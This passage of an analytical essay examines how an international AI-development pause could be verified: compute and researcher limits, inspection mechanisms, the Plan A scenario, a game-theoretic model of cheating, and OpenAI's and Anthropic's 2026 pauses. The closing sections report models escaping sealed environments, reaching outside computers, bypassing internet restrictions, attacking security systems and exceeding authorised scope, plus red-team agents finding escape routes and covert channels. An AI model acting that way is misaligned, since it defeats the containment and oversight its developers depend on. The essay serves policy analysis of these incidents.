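These figures leave out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that showed which ideas were worth using, so the innovations took more computation than the figures suggest. They also cover only pre-training, although developers have made much of their progress in later stages. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Such limits may come to have more effect, because the computation used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about two and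 a half times a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s.

Small experiments can also fail to show which ideas matter. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it didn't look very useful until models grew. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

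This evidence is encouraging for inspectors, because a hidden team would need a larger, more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas were good. But the transformer is one of those two changes, and its inventors needed very little computation to come up with it. A hidden team could also develop ideas with little computation and wait for a chance to use more chips.

The researchers themselves may be easier to find. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical reports. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Far fewer may be indispensable. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, though, and millions have some technical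 knowledge of AI. In his later paper, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the people whose work could matter, a number that a large intelligence service could perhaps keep track of.

Most of these people would stop if the work became a crime, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher's informal guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. With 5,000 researchers at the start, that leaves the equivalent of 50 to 500, and the Amazon executive thought fewer than 500 could build a frontier model. Those who remained would have fewer chips, less money and nobody to discuss their results with, so they would get much less done. But the guess is not evidence that a legal ban would be enough without inspections.

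### Finding hidden work and relabelled work

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Eight are meant to uncover covert projects, twelve to monitor declared organisations, five to check how known chips are being used, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He treats them all as ways to find or prevent forbidden research, but finding a secret laboratory is a different task from recognising forbidden research in a known one, and few of the mechanisms do both well.

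Whistleblowers could expose violations in some cases. States would set up anonymous channels and might pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft adds asylum for informants and their families, and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them. An employee can reveal that a laboratory exists, or that its capabilities work has been relabelled as safety research, because she may have heard her managers choose the experiments first and think of a safety purpose afterwards. But she is unlikely to report anything if she thinks the safety purpose is genuine or the treaty is foolish.

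Embedded auditors would work full time inside selected organisations, much as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They could not find undeclared laboratories, but inside a declared one they would have a good chance of spotting relabelling, because they could compare a team's stated aim with what it measures. For example, they would question a team that claims to study the oversight of AI-written code but only measures how well its model writes code. The job would be much harder than a nuclear inspector's, because an auditor would often have to judge the likely effects of unfinished research and would need to be nearly as expert as the people doing it. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so companies in each country might reasonably wonder what the other country's auditors were learning.

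With automated code review, an AI system would screen an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents. To protect trade secrets, it might report to inspectors only that a program contained a new training algorithm, for example, without showing them the program. Inspectors would need to know that the organisation had submitted everything, and that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to ignore violations. This method can't find a hidden project, because it covers only the code that is submitted. It could catch a new algorithm whatever the project was called, but code often doesn't reveal what a project is for. A program that rewards a model for honest answers may be almost identical to one that rewards it for solving harder problems, because the difference is in the data.

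Reviewing training runs for new methods is cleverer, because it uses the large clusters that inspectors already watch to catch work done elsewhere. A covert team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a big cluster to make full use of it. If the owners of big clusters had to submit all their training code, reviewers could ask where any unfamiliar method came from. The review wouldn't catch a team with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

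This review would have trouble with relabelled work because honest safety teams invent methods too. If reviewers rejected every new method, they would stop much alignment research. If they approved methods from safety projects, a company could submit a capabilities method as a safety method, and after approval every known cluster could use it legally. The whitelist would reliably keep unknown methods out of large runs, but it would have the same weakness, because officials would first have to choose which methods to put on it.

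Scher also suggests that laboratories register their plans before starting controlled research. A company that then did something else would have little excuse, although he accepts that it's inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. Outside tests of finished models could reveal an unexplained rise in capability. Inspectors would then have a reason to investigate, but they wouldn't know from the tests which project caused the rise or whether anyone intended it.

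### When AI systems do the research

Counting researchers helps check a ban only while people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer by themselves. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when a treaty came into force.

A covert project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Anyone with a capable model could run many copies of it, and smaller versions might run on consumer hardware. Interviews, employment records and offers of asylum would be useless when the researchers are programs, and only a few technicians might know enough about the project to report it. The clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would also become more dangerous, because their owners could use them to run AI researchers and small experiments.

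Inspectors would have to monitor the models instead. One option is software that scans everything going into and out of models on known chips for forbidden research. AI companies already use similar filters to catch other kinds of misuse, but people can disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that the filters would have to cover nearly every chip. Another option is to build chips that run only approved models. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Scher also suggests preventing anyone from creating models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data, but this would not affect capable models that already exist.

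He sees one advantage in the change, since people have fewer legal and moral objections to close surveillance of an AI system than of a human being. This is true when an AI system works alone, but a filter that scans every request to a chatbot also monitors its users, most of whom will have nothing to do with AI research.

### Free inquiry and surveillance

The draft would restrict what scientists may investigate, teach and publish, and would have governments track many of them. Under Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It*, officials could monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research or now worked in a neighbouring field. The paper drops "whereabouts" but keeps the rest, including interviews by American and Chinese officials, which the researcher's own government may supervise. Penalties might have to be severe, and a footnote suggests that the parties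 consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Scher adds monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and polygraphs, although he notes that polygraphs have not been scientifically shown to be reliable for screening.

American courts might not allow all of this. The nearest legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech, so the question is still open. Far more people work on AI than ever designed nuclear bombs, so a ban on publishing AI methods would have a much wider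 effect.

Scher and colleagues reply that research restrictions are regrettable but necessary, and that they can be narrow. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit that the ban may have to be fairly broad within it. It's hard to know how much weight to give this hope, because they haven't settled what the ban would cover, and the website version would be very broad.

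They also accept that a government could misuse a system for tracking researchers and monitoring computers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites, conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear publications, and that safeguards such as shared international control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power in this way. For anyone who doubts either, the proposal means a certain loss of liberty in return for protection from an unlikely danger. Transparency would also be difficult in a system that has to keep dangerous discoveries secret.

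Scher also warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly. He prefers whistleblowers partly because they intrude very little on anyone else, and he would have automated reviews refer a case to a human only when necessary. That would help with privacy, but a researcher whose work the software wrongly flagged would still need someone to appeal to. The draft has no court for researchers, who can only ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change its categories.

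Alignment researchers would face especially close monitoring. Scher defines researchers as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles forbidden work, and almost anyone who trains models to make them safer fits that definition. Some would accept auditors, interviews and monitored computers in exchange for the pause they wanted. Others would probably move to a field where they could publish freely, which would slow the alignment work needed to end the halt.

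## Would the United States and China join a pause and stay in it?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold AI back and succeed. Thomas Larsen wrote it with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes.

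Plan A describes a hoped-for scenario rather than a forecast. In it, the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests, cheating if necessary. This makes it poor evidence about whether a real American president would sign such a deal. It is more useful for understanding why China might sign and what could keep both countries from breaking the agreement.

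### A deal in 2029 and a pause in 2035

In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to halt, for about six months, all AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Companies then resume training stronger models, but in data centres that both countries inspect and under a capability limit that the governments raise together. In 2035, when the models match the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. Safety research continues for five years, with the models doing much of it, and development restarts in 2040.

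So the pause would come after six more years of progress, which would already have changed the world a great deal. In the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the economy roughly doubles every year. These figures seem to fit Kokotajlo's remark to Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

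In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for the plan, gives two reasons for China to join. It would have much the same fears as the United States, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be giving up its lead, so its government would have to fear losing control of AI more than it valued being ahead. China would have less reason to settle for a tie if it caught up before the negotiations, so the best time for a deal may be while the United States is still ahead.

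The AI Futures Project also considered stopping completely in 2029, which it calls Plan S. Its main objection is that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another race, according to the passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The group would rather use the years of cooperation to train better models under supervision and have them work on alignment. It says people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that stronger models would either help safety research little or add more danger than they removed. This is close to the disagreement between Miotti and Amodei, but it also depends on how long governments can keep to an agreement.

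Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Companies would keep building data centres under the deal, so the legal stock of chips would grow. To make a collapse less dangerous, China would build its new centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its chips to keep them from the other. That might work, but in a crisis each government would also have a reason to act first, before the other had decided to destroy its chips.

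### How Plan A sorts the research

Plan A has no blanket exemption for safety research. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to the scenario, the two governments decide how fast capability may rise, which algorithms to ban, and which lines of research offer enough safety to justify the capability they add. The plan's example of an algorithm that would be hard to judge is a new model design that learns from less data but is also easier to interpret. Its example of a research programme that would be hard to judge is scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for them to check unaided. For such a programme, officials would ask whether the results were likely to help show that a model was safe.

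This seems more honest than a treaty that permits "safety research" and bans "capabilities research", because much of the work is both. As under the MIRI draft, a company would gain little by renaming a project. But officials would have to make many judgements, and each government would bring its own interests to them.

The planners hope openness would improve the decisions. Under their proposal for "total research transparency", frontier companies would immediately open nearly all their code, experiments and training runs to the public, but keep the models' parameters and some of the data secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models, so outside scientists could test a company's claim that its new method was mainly about safety.

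Publicity would also make relabelling less profitable. A company that had to publish a better algorithm immediately would lose its advantage over competitors, so it would have less reason to fund capabilities research under any name. This improves on inspections alone, which can get a company punished for cheating but leave the rewards in place. Governments, though, may want better AI for reasons unrelated to market share. Publication would also pass any capability spillover on to secret projects, as it would from the hardwired pause's scientific preserves.

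The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure area and nothing was released except partly censored reports, it expects 47 per cent to leak, mostly in the memories of people going home. If the researchers could not leave or communicate, it expects 14 per cent to leak. The group admits that it has no expertise in security, so the estimates are useful mainly for ranking the three arrangements. Its main answer to leaks is to prevent the discovery of new algorithmic secrets, which again requires deciding which research to allow.

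A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. Plan A explains at length how each country would see what the other was doing, but not how they would settle a dispute about it. In a passage quoted in the short summary, the countries discuss research that one of them dislikes and "perhaps agree to ban it", which implies that the research continues unless both agree to stop it. Under the MIRI draft's whitelist, a new method stays out of large training runs until officials approve it. The difference matters most for research with mixed effects, because under Plan A the country that benefits from a method could keep it legal by refusing to agree to a ban.

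Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is more favourable, arguing that openness would let people find out which practices are frightening and stop them. People probably would find out more, but whether they would stop those practices depends on the procedure that the critic found missing.

### Why waiting gives a cheat an advantage

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out when a pause like Plan A's could survive. The model, in his paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Its scale of capability starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader uses half its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers, and it covers the whole scale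 in 18 months.

The leader's speed depends on how good its models are and how much computing power it has. Better models make research more productive, so with the same computing power it goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a company needs four times as much to double its pace. Installed computing power doubles every six months.

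The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at the start provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops alone, the follower takes about twelve months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer and has to do the last part largely by itself. Gan took the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project's example, and the 81 per cent follows from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

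If both countries stop, the gap stays the same, but data centres keep growing. A follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year, it has four times the computing power and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months. Gan's "response window" is this catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart its own programme. Inspectors therefore have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on, although a comparison of the two countries' models would show no change.

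### What the inspections have to achieve

Gan asks when cheating would be worth the risk. In the main example, each country values keeping the pause at 2.5, cheating with no response from its rival at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while its rival advances at 0.6. If a country is caught cheating in time, its rival resumes work and the two end up in an open race.

If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the window, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. With a twelve-month window, they need about a 3 per cent chance of finding the secret programme in any one month. Halving the window roughly doubles the monthly chance they need and doubles the cost of monitoring.

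Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0), so it would not pay more than that for inspections. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives a monthly chance of about 5.6 per cent of detecting cheating, which is enough to deter it only while the window is longer than 6.9 months. The follower's window falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, the countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring needed, because it would cost more than the agreement was worth.

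| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

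When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because Gan's example pause lasts 36 months and the scheduled restart is by then too close for a country that cheated to catch up first. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, and in the main example it would run into trouble before month 20.

These months are too uncertain to use in planning a treaty. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Changing the inputs can move the dates a long way. In the main example, an open race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but Gan's simulation of both countries racing at full speed, fitted partly to the AI Futures Project's estimates, gives about 80 per cent. When he uses the higher figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching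 the follower cheating. Its threat to restart the race is then empty, and cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A government that takes the danger very seriously may therefore be keen to sign an agreement but unable to enforce it.

In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious defeat. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader and still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first. The follower wins by cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it can use the lead to attack or coerce the leader. That is possible, but military planners could judge it better than economists.

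Plan A could make a secret advance more tempting, and so shorten the period of cooperation, by making the two countries more equal. The AI Futures Project wants transparency to help companies in other countries catch up, so that no one gains too much power. If that worked, China would be nearly level with the United States by 2035. Gan finds that cooperation between equals lasts 12.4 months if a country that cheats must gain a year's progress for a decisive lead, and can't start at all if six months' progress is enough.

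On the other hand, Gan's cheat runs its whole research programme in secret, which would be very hard if inspectors were watching 98.5 per cent of its chips. Gan doesn't calculate what would happen if the cheat had only the other 1.5 per cent, but the same equations can be used to work it out. At the start of the pause, the follower would need about two years to catch up instead of one. Its window would stay above 6.9 months for more than four years, even if its hidden chips also doubled every six months. If it couldn't add more hidden chips, the window would stop shrinking. A reliable count of chips therefore matters more to the length of a pause than most of the other terms.

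### When safety research adds capability

In Gan's model, safety research helps sustain an agreement. If both countries match the leader's level of safety research and verify this, the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement can be sustained until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The result appeals to people who want a safety exemption because it gives governments a selfish reason to include one.

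But Gan leaves safety research out of the equation for progress, so no amount of it makes a model more capable. This is a sensible way to isolate the benefits of safety research, but it assumes away the main problem with exempting safety work from a pause, which is that the research could also advance capabilities.

The same equations can be used to estimate roughly how large that problem is. Suppose companies spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety during the pause, and a fifth of that work advances capability as much as ordinary capabilities research would. The fifth is an invented figure, and the calculation is not in Gan's paper. That fifth would use 1 per cent of all computing power, which is a fiftieth of what companies use for capabilities research at full speed. Because progress follows the square root of computing power, capability would advance at about 14 per cent of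 full speed, for the same model and the same total computing power. If safety research received 20 per cent of computing power, capability would advance at about 28 per cent of full speed.

The table also includes a 55 per cent share, which safety would get if companies moved all their capabilities computing into it, as in one kind of pause Gan describes. The last two columns show how long AI would take to get from the bottom of the scale to the top on spillover alone, compared with 18 months at full speed.

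| Computing power for safety | Speed of capability progress | Time if computing power doubles every six months | Time if computing power stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% of full speed | 46 months | 19 years |
| 20% | 28% | 35 months | 9 years |
| 55% | 47% | 28 months | 6 years |

If computing power kept growing, even the smallest programme would cross the whole scale in less time than Plan A's five-year pause, without anyone breaking a rule. Plan A would start its pause at the top of the scale, where models would be far better at research, so the same spillover would produce faster progress.

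Under the square-root rule, even small leaks from safety research into capabilities work matter. To hold progress to 1 per cent of full speed, companies could let only a thousandth of a 5 per cent safety programme spill over. This may exaggerate the danger, since nobody knows whether the rule holds for such small amounts of research, and a team looking for safer models will often find nothing that makes them more capable. Still, the rule is discouraging for officials who hope to make a loose exemption safe by trimming it, because cutting the safety share from 20 to 5 per cent removes three quarters of the research but only halves the speed.

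Freezing the stock of chips has a much larger effect, lengthening the time needed from under four years to about nineteen for the 5 per cent programme. It would also stop the response window from shrinking, and the treaty would not have to forbid any safety experiments. The AI Futures Project chose to allow more chips to be built because it wants huge numbers of AI researchers working on alignment, and because a large legal stock makes any hidden stock relatively less important. Both aims are reasonable, but building more chips makes the exemption far more dangerous if spillover is anywhere near a fifth.

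### The case that no treaty would hold

Gan finds that open racing remains a stable outcome even where cooperation is possible. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, and no amount of affordable inspection changes that. The two countries would therefore need some initial trust, or at least a shared scare, before inspections could be effective.

People who doubt that the United States and China would stay in a pause can point to nuclear arms control. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. The United Nations still doesn't accept the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its weapons. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran when it had been in operation for little more than two years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear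 weapons, broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

The record is better than this list suggests. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But that treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while the other members agreed to do without. A pause would require the two leading powers to stop, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison. These limited both arsenals for about three decades, with interruptions, which is six times as long as a five-year pause. Secret violations would matter more with AI, however. A hidden AI project might completely change the balance of power, whereas a few hidden missiles would have changed little because the rivals already had enough to destroy each other.

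Inspections create another difficulty. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove a country's compliance also exposes it to its enemies. Gan cites this argument but counts only the money spent on monitoring, so the model leaves out this exposure, which may be the largest drawback. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies and large parts of the American executive branch to dislike total transparency. An American official would see publishing frontier algorithms as much like handing them to China.

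Scher and colleagues concede that under their treaty the United States would lose its lead and inspections might expose sensitive information. They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Their position is consistent, but it will persuade only governments that already believe in the danger.

The AI Futures Project points out, in comparing Plan A with Plan S, that inspectors could verify a complete halt to AI research that needs much computing power by counting chips and visiting buildings, without reading anyone's code. They would need to examine the research itself only if some of it continued. An exemption that lets safety teams train models therefore makes the treaty more intrusive, and harder for suspicious governments to sign. MIRI's proposed ban on research methods would still need closer inspection, but a simpler ban on large-scale work might not.

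AI companies might be harder to win over than the Chinese government. The AI Futures Project predicts that the leading ones will oppose Plan A and convince themselves that a different strategy, one that lets them keep their power, is better for humanity. In the scenario, a wise president overrules them. A real president and the next one would have to do so repeatedly for years, while the economy became increasingly dependent on those companies.

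### Who would decide that the pause is over

Even if a pause succeeded, someone would have to end it. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early. Negotiators of an AI pause would have to write the conditions for ending it almost from scratch.

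A fixed end date is simple, and everybody can tell when it has arrived. But the pause would end whether or not AI had become safe, and companies expecting this would spend its last years preparing to train much larger models. Some people would prefer no end date. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties could still end such an agreement by consent, but a single country would usually have no right to withdraw, so governments might refuse to sign.

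A council of scientists could instead decide when the danger had fallen far enough to end the pause. It might compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the pause. Finke expects governments to resist this. One government may worry more about unemployment than extinction, and another may accept risks that the council would not. Both would have to let foreigners and academics decide when their most important industry could resume.

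The parties could narrow the council's job by asking it whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. Companies would then know what they had to achieve, but they would also have an incentive to satisfy the wording of the list even if their models were unsafe. Finke warns about this pressure, and adds that people who benefit from the pause may try to prolong it after the danger has passed. Many of the qualified experts would work for AI companies or depend on funding for safety research, so a council might include some members biased toward ending the pause early and others biased toward prolonging it.

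The council would also depend on safety research allowed under the exemption for its evidence. If safety teams can study only weak models, the council may never learn enough to end the pause. But if they can train strong ones, those models may keep getting more capable while the council deliberates, so its evidence would always be about older models.

Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. This reasonably postpones the hardest question, because nobody can yet say what would prove a superintelligent system safe. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The typical emergency would be a country outside the treaty that had bought enough chips for a forbidden training run and was building a data centre to house them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four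 months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up.

Four months' notice is longer than the three months the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but it should not apply when a country is responding to cheating. If the leader in Gan's example had to wait four months after catching the follower, cooperation would stop being sustainable in about the fourth month of the pause. A country would need the right to restart as soon as it had proof of a violation, and the treaty would have to settle in advance what counts as proof and who judges it.

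## What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and kept running in their 2026 pauses

No treaty has yet halted frontier research, but in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own. They did so after their models had gone beyond their limits during tests or training, in several cases reaching other organisations' computers. No government ordered the halts and no rival agreed to match them, so they tested a pause only under very easy conditions. They are useful mainly because the companies had to describe what they had stopped.

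Most of it was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for doing well. Each task comes in an "environment", which contains the files and tools the model may use and the program that scores the result. Because the model can often run code there, a badly sealed environment may let it reach real systems. Pre-training doesn't give the model such tools, so this risk is much lower.

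### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI announced several overlapping halts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks, and kept its largest planned such run on hold for longer. From 7 August it suspected that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it required the strictest security for all work on that model. Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August, until systems that met the standard were available.

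OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations during its pause, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention pre-training.

A treaty that covered only models "intended for deployment" would, read literally, exempt a model that a company trains only for its own researchers, even though such a model can also escape and help build the next one. A company could also call a model experimental while training it and decide to sell it afterwards. There is no sign that OpenAI used the phrase to keep a project going.

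*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's second account of the same events, says the two-week pause covered "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". This description no longer mentions deployment, and it doesn't explain what "certain" excludes. In August OpenAI had described the large run as "planned", but *Path to Astra* says it "restarted" on 28 August. Outsiders can't tell whether the run had begun before the pause. An inspector would want to know, because a half-trained model may already be stronger than anything on the market.

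OpenAI also resumed work in an order that would be odd under a treaty. In mid-August its small runs continued while the largest was paused. By 1 September the largest had resumed, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It was judging each run by whether it was secure and well monitored, and considered size only because a bigger run might produce a more dangerous model. That makes sense if the aim is to keep models from escaping. It would not help a treaty meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, because the largest run could proceed as soon as its environment was secure.

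### Priority for safety work

The summer pause also affected research for later models, since OpenAI held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra beyond the two weeks. OpenAI did not say that safety research was exempt. It said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which suggests that some of this work had also stopped and would be the first to resume.

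A treaty could copy this arrangement. Safety teams would have to meet the same security conditions as everyone else, but they would get the first places in approved facilities. Officials would still need to decide which projects were safety projects. A mistake would do less harm than under an exemption, though, because a capabilities project relabelled as safety would start earlier but still work in a monitored building under the same rules. This advantage disappears in a real pause, where capabilities work never gets a place, because the safety label would then decide whether a project could run, just as it would under an exemption.

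OpenAI said the smaller training runs that continued in August had a safety purpose. They were meant to show how the models behaved, test the safeguards and provide evidence of alignment before the large run went ahead. OpenAI didn't say how many of these runs there were, how large they were, or whether any also tested methods for making the next model more capable.

OpenAI used the two weeks partly to strengthen its alignment training, and it also credits several longer projects for Astra's better behaviour. In one set of tests without the usual cyber safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, but if the result holds up, it is a real gain in safety. It also removed an obstacle to selling Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, six days after restarting the large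 run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a company needs safety research to end its own pause, it has a strong incentive to do that research quickly and some incentive to accept the results early.

### The September pause

On 20 September OpenAI stopped another training run after a containment failure. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This sounds far wider than the summer pause. It explicitly included evaluations, which had partly continued in August.

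But the sentence has two meanings. If "with tool-use" modifies only "inference", OpenAI stopped all training of those models, including pre-training. If it modifies all three nouns, training without tools could continue. Business Standard read it the first way. OpenAI's later statement, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, fits the second reading somewhat better, because it says that the company "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" also suggests that customers could use Astra and its tools throughout the pause. Two governments that had signed a treaty containing the September sentence could have followed it in good faith and done quite different things.

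OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network, and it had to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. For the red-teaming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it used its strongest models for this. The pause was on running its most capable models with tools, which OpenAI apparently did for this red-teaming. If so, the pause had a safety exemption that the September wording didn't mention.

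The exemption was reasonable, since a weak attacker would have proved little. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of sealed environments and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. But a team of agents that can find unknown flaws is also a better hacking system than OpenAI had before. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a post in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that the tools it had built around its cyber models should be useful to defenders generally. Those tools might serve attackers just as well, so an official who had approved the project as a security test would have had to decide what to do about them.

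OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, or slightly fewer for the runs it stopped after the first one, but said it would never resume training the model involved in the incident. Its other frontier models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI didn't say what those improvements would look like. The restriction limits what models can reach during training but doesn't cap how capable they may become.

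The Wall Street Journal reported in late September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the company can still study it, use it internally, or train its base model (the product of pre-training) further. Stopping internal use is a separate decision, which OpenAI had made about a different model earlier in the summer. A treaty that banned only the release of stronger models would let companies keep building them for internal use.

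### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's halts were narrower. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. Both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for better monitoring software.

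The first work Anthropic stopped was safety testing. Cyber evaluations measure how much harm a model could do, and the MIRI draft would permit safety evaluations in some cases even above its training limit. But evaluators run the models thousands of times, with reduced safeguards, on tasks that reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. An exemption for all evaluations would cover some of a laboratory's riskiest work, even though a test doesn't by itself make a model more capable.

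Anthropic let the evaluations resume under conditions on how they are run. By default the model must have no internet access, and evaluators must try to break the sealed environment before using it and check that the task can be solved. The instructions must state what is off limits, and a monitor must be able to end the test. An inspector could check most of these conditions without judging anyone's motives, which would help in a treaty. However, none of them would detect a capabilities project that was properly sealed.

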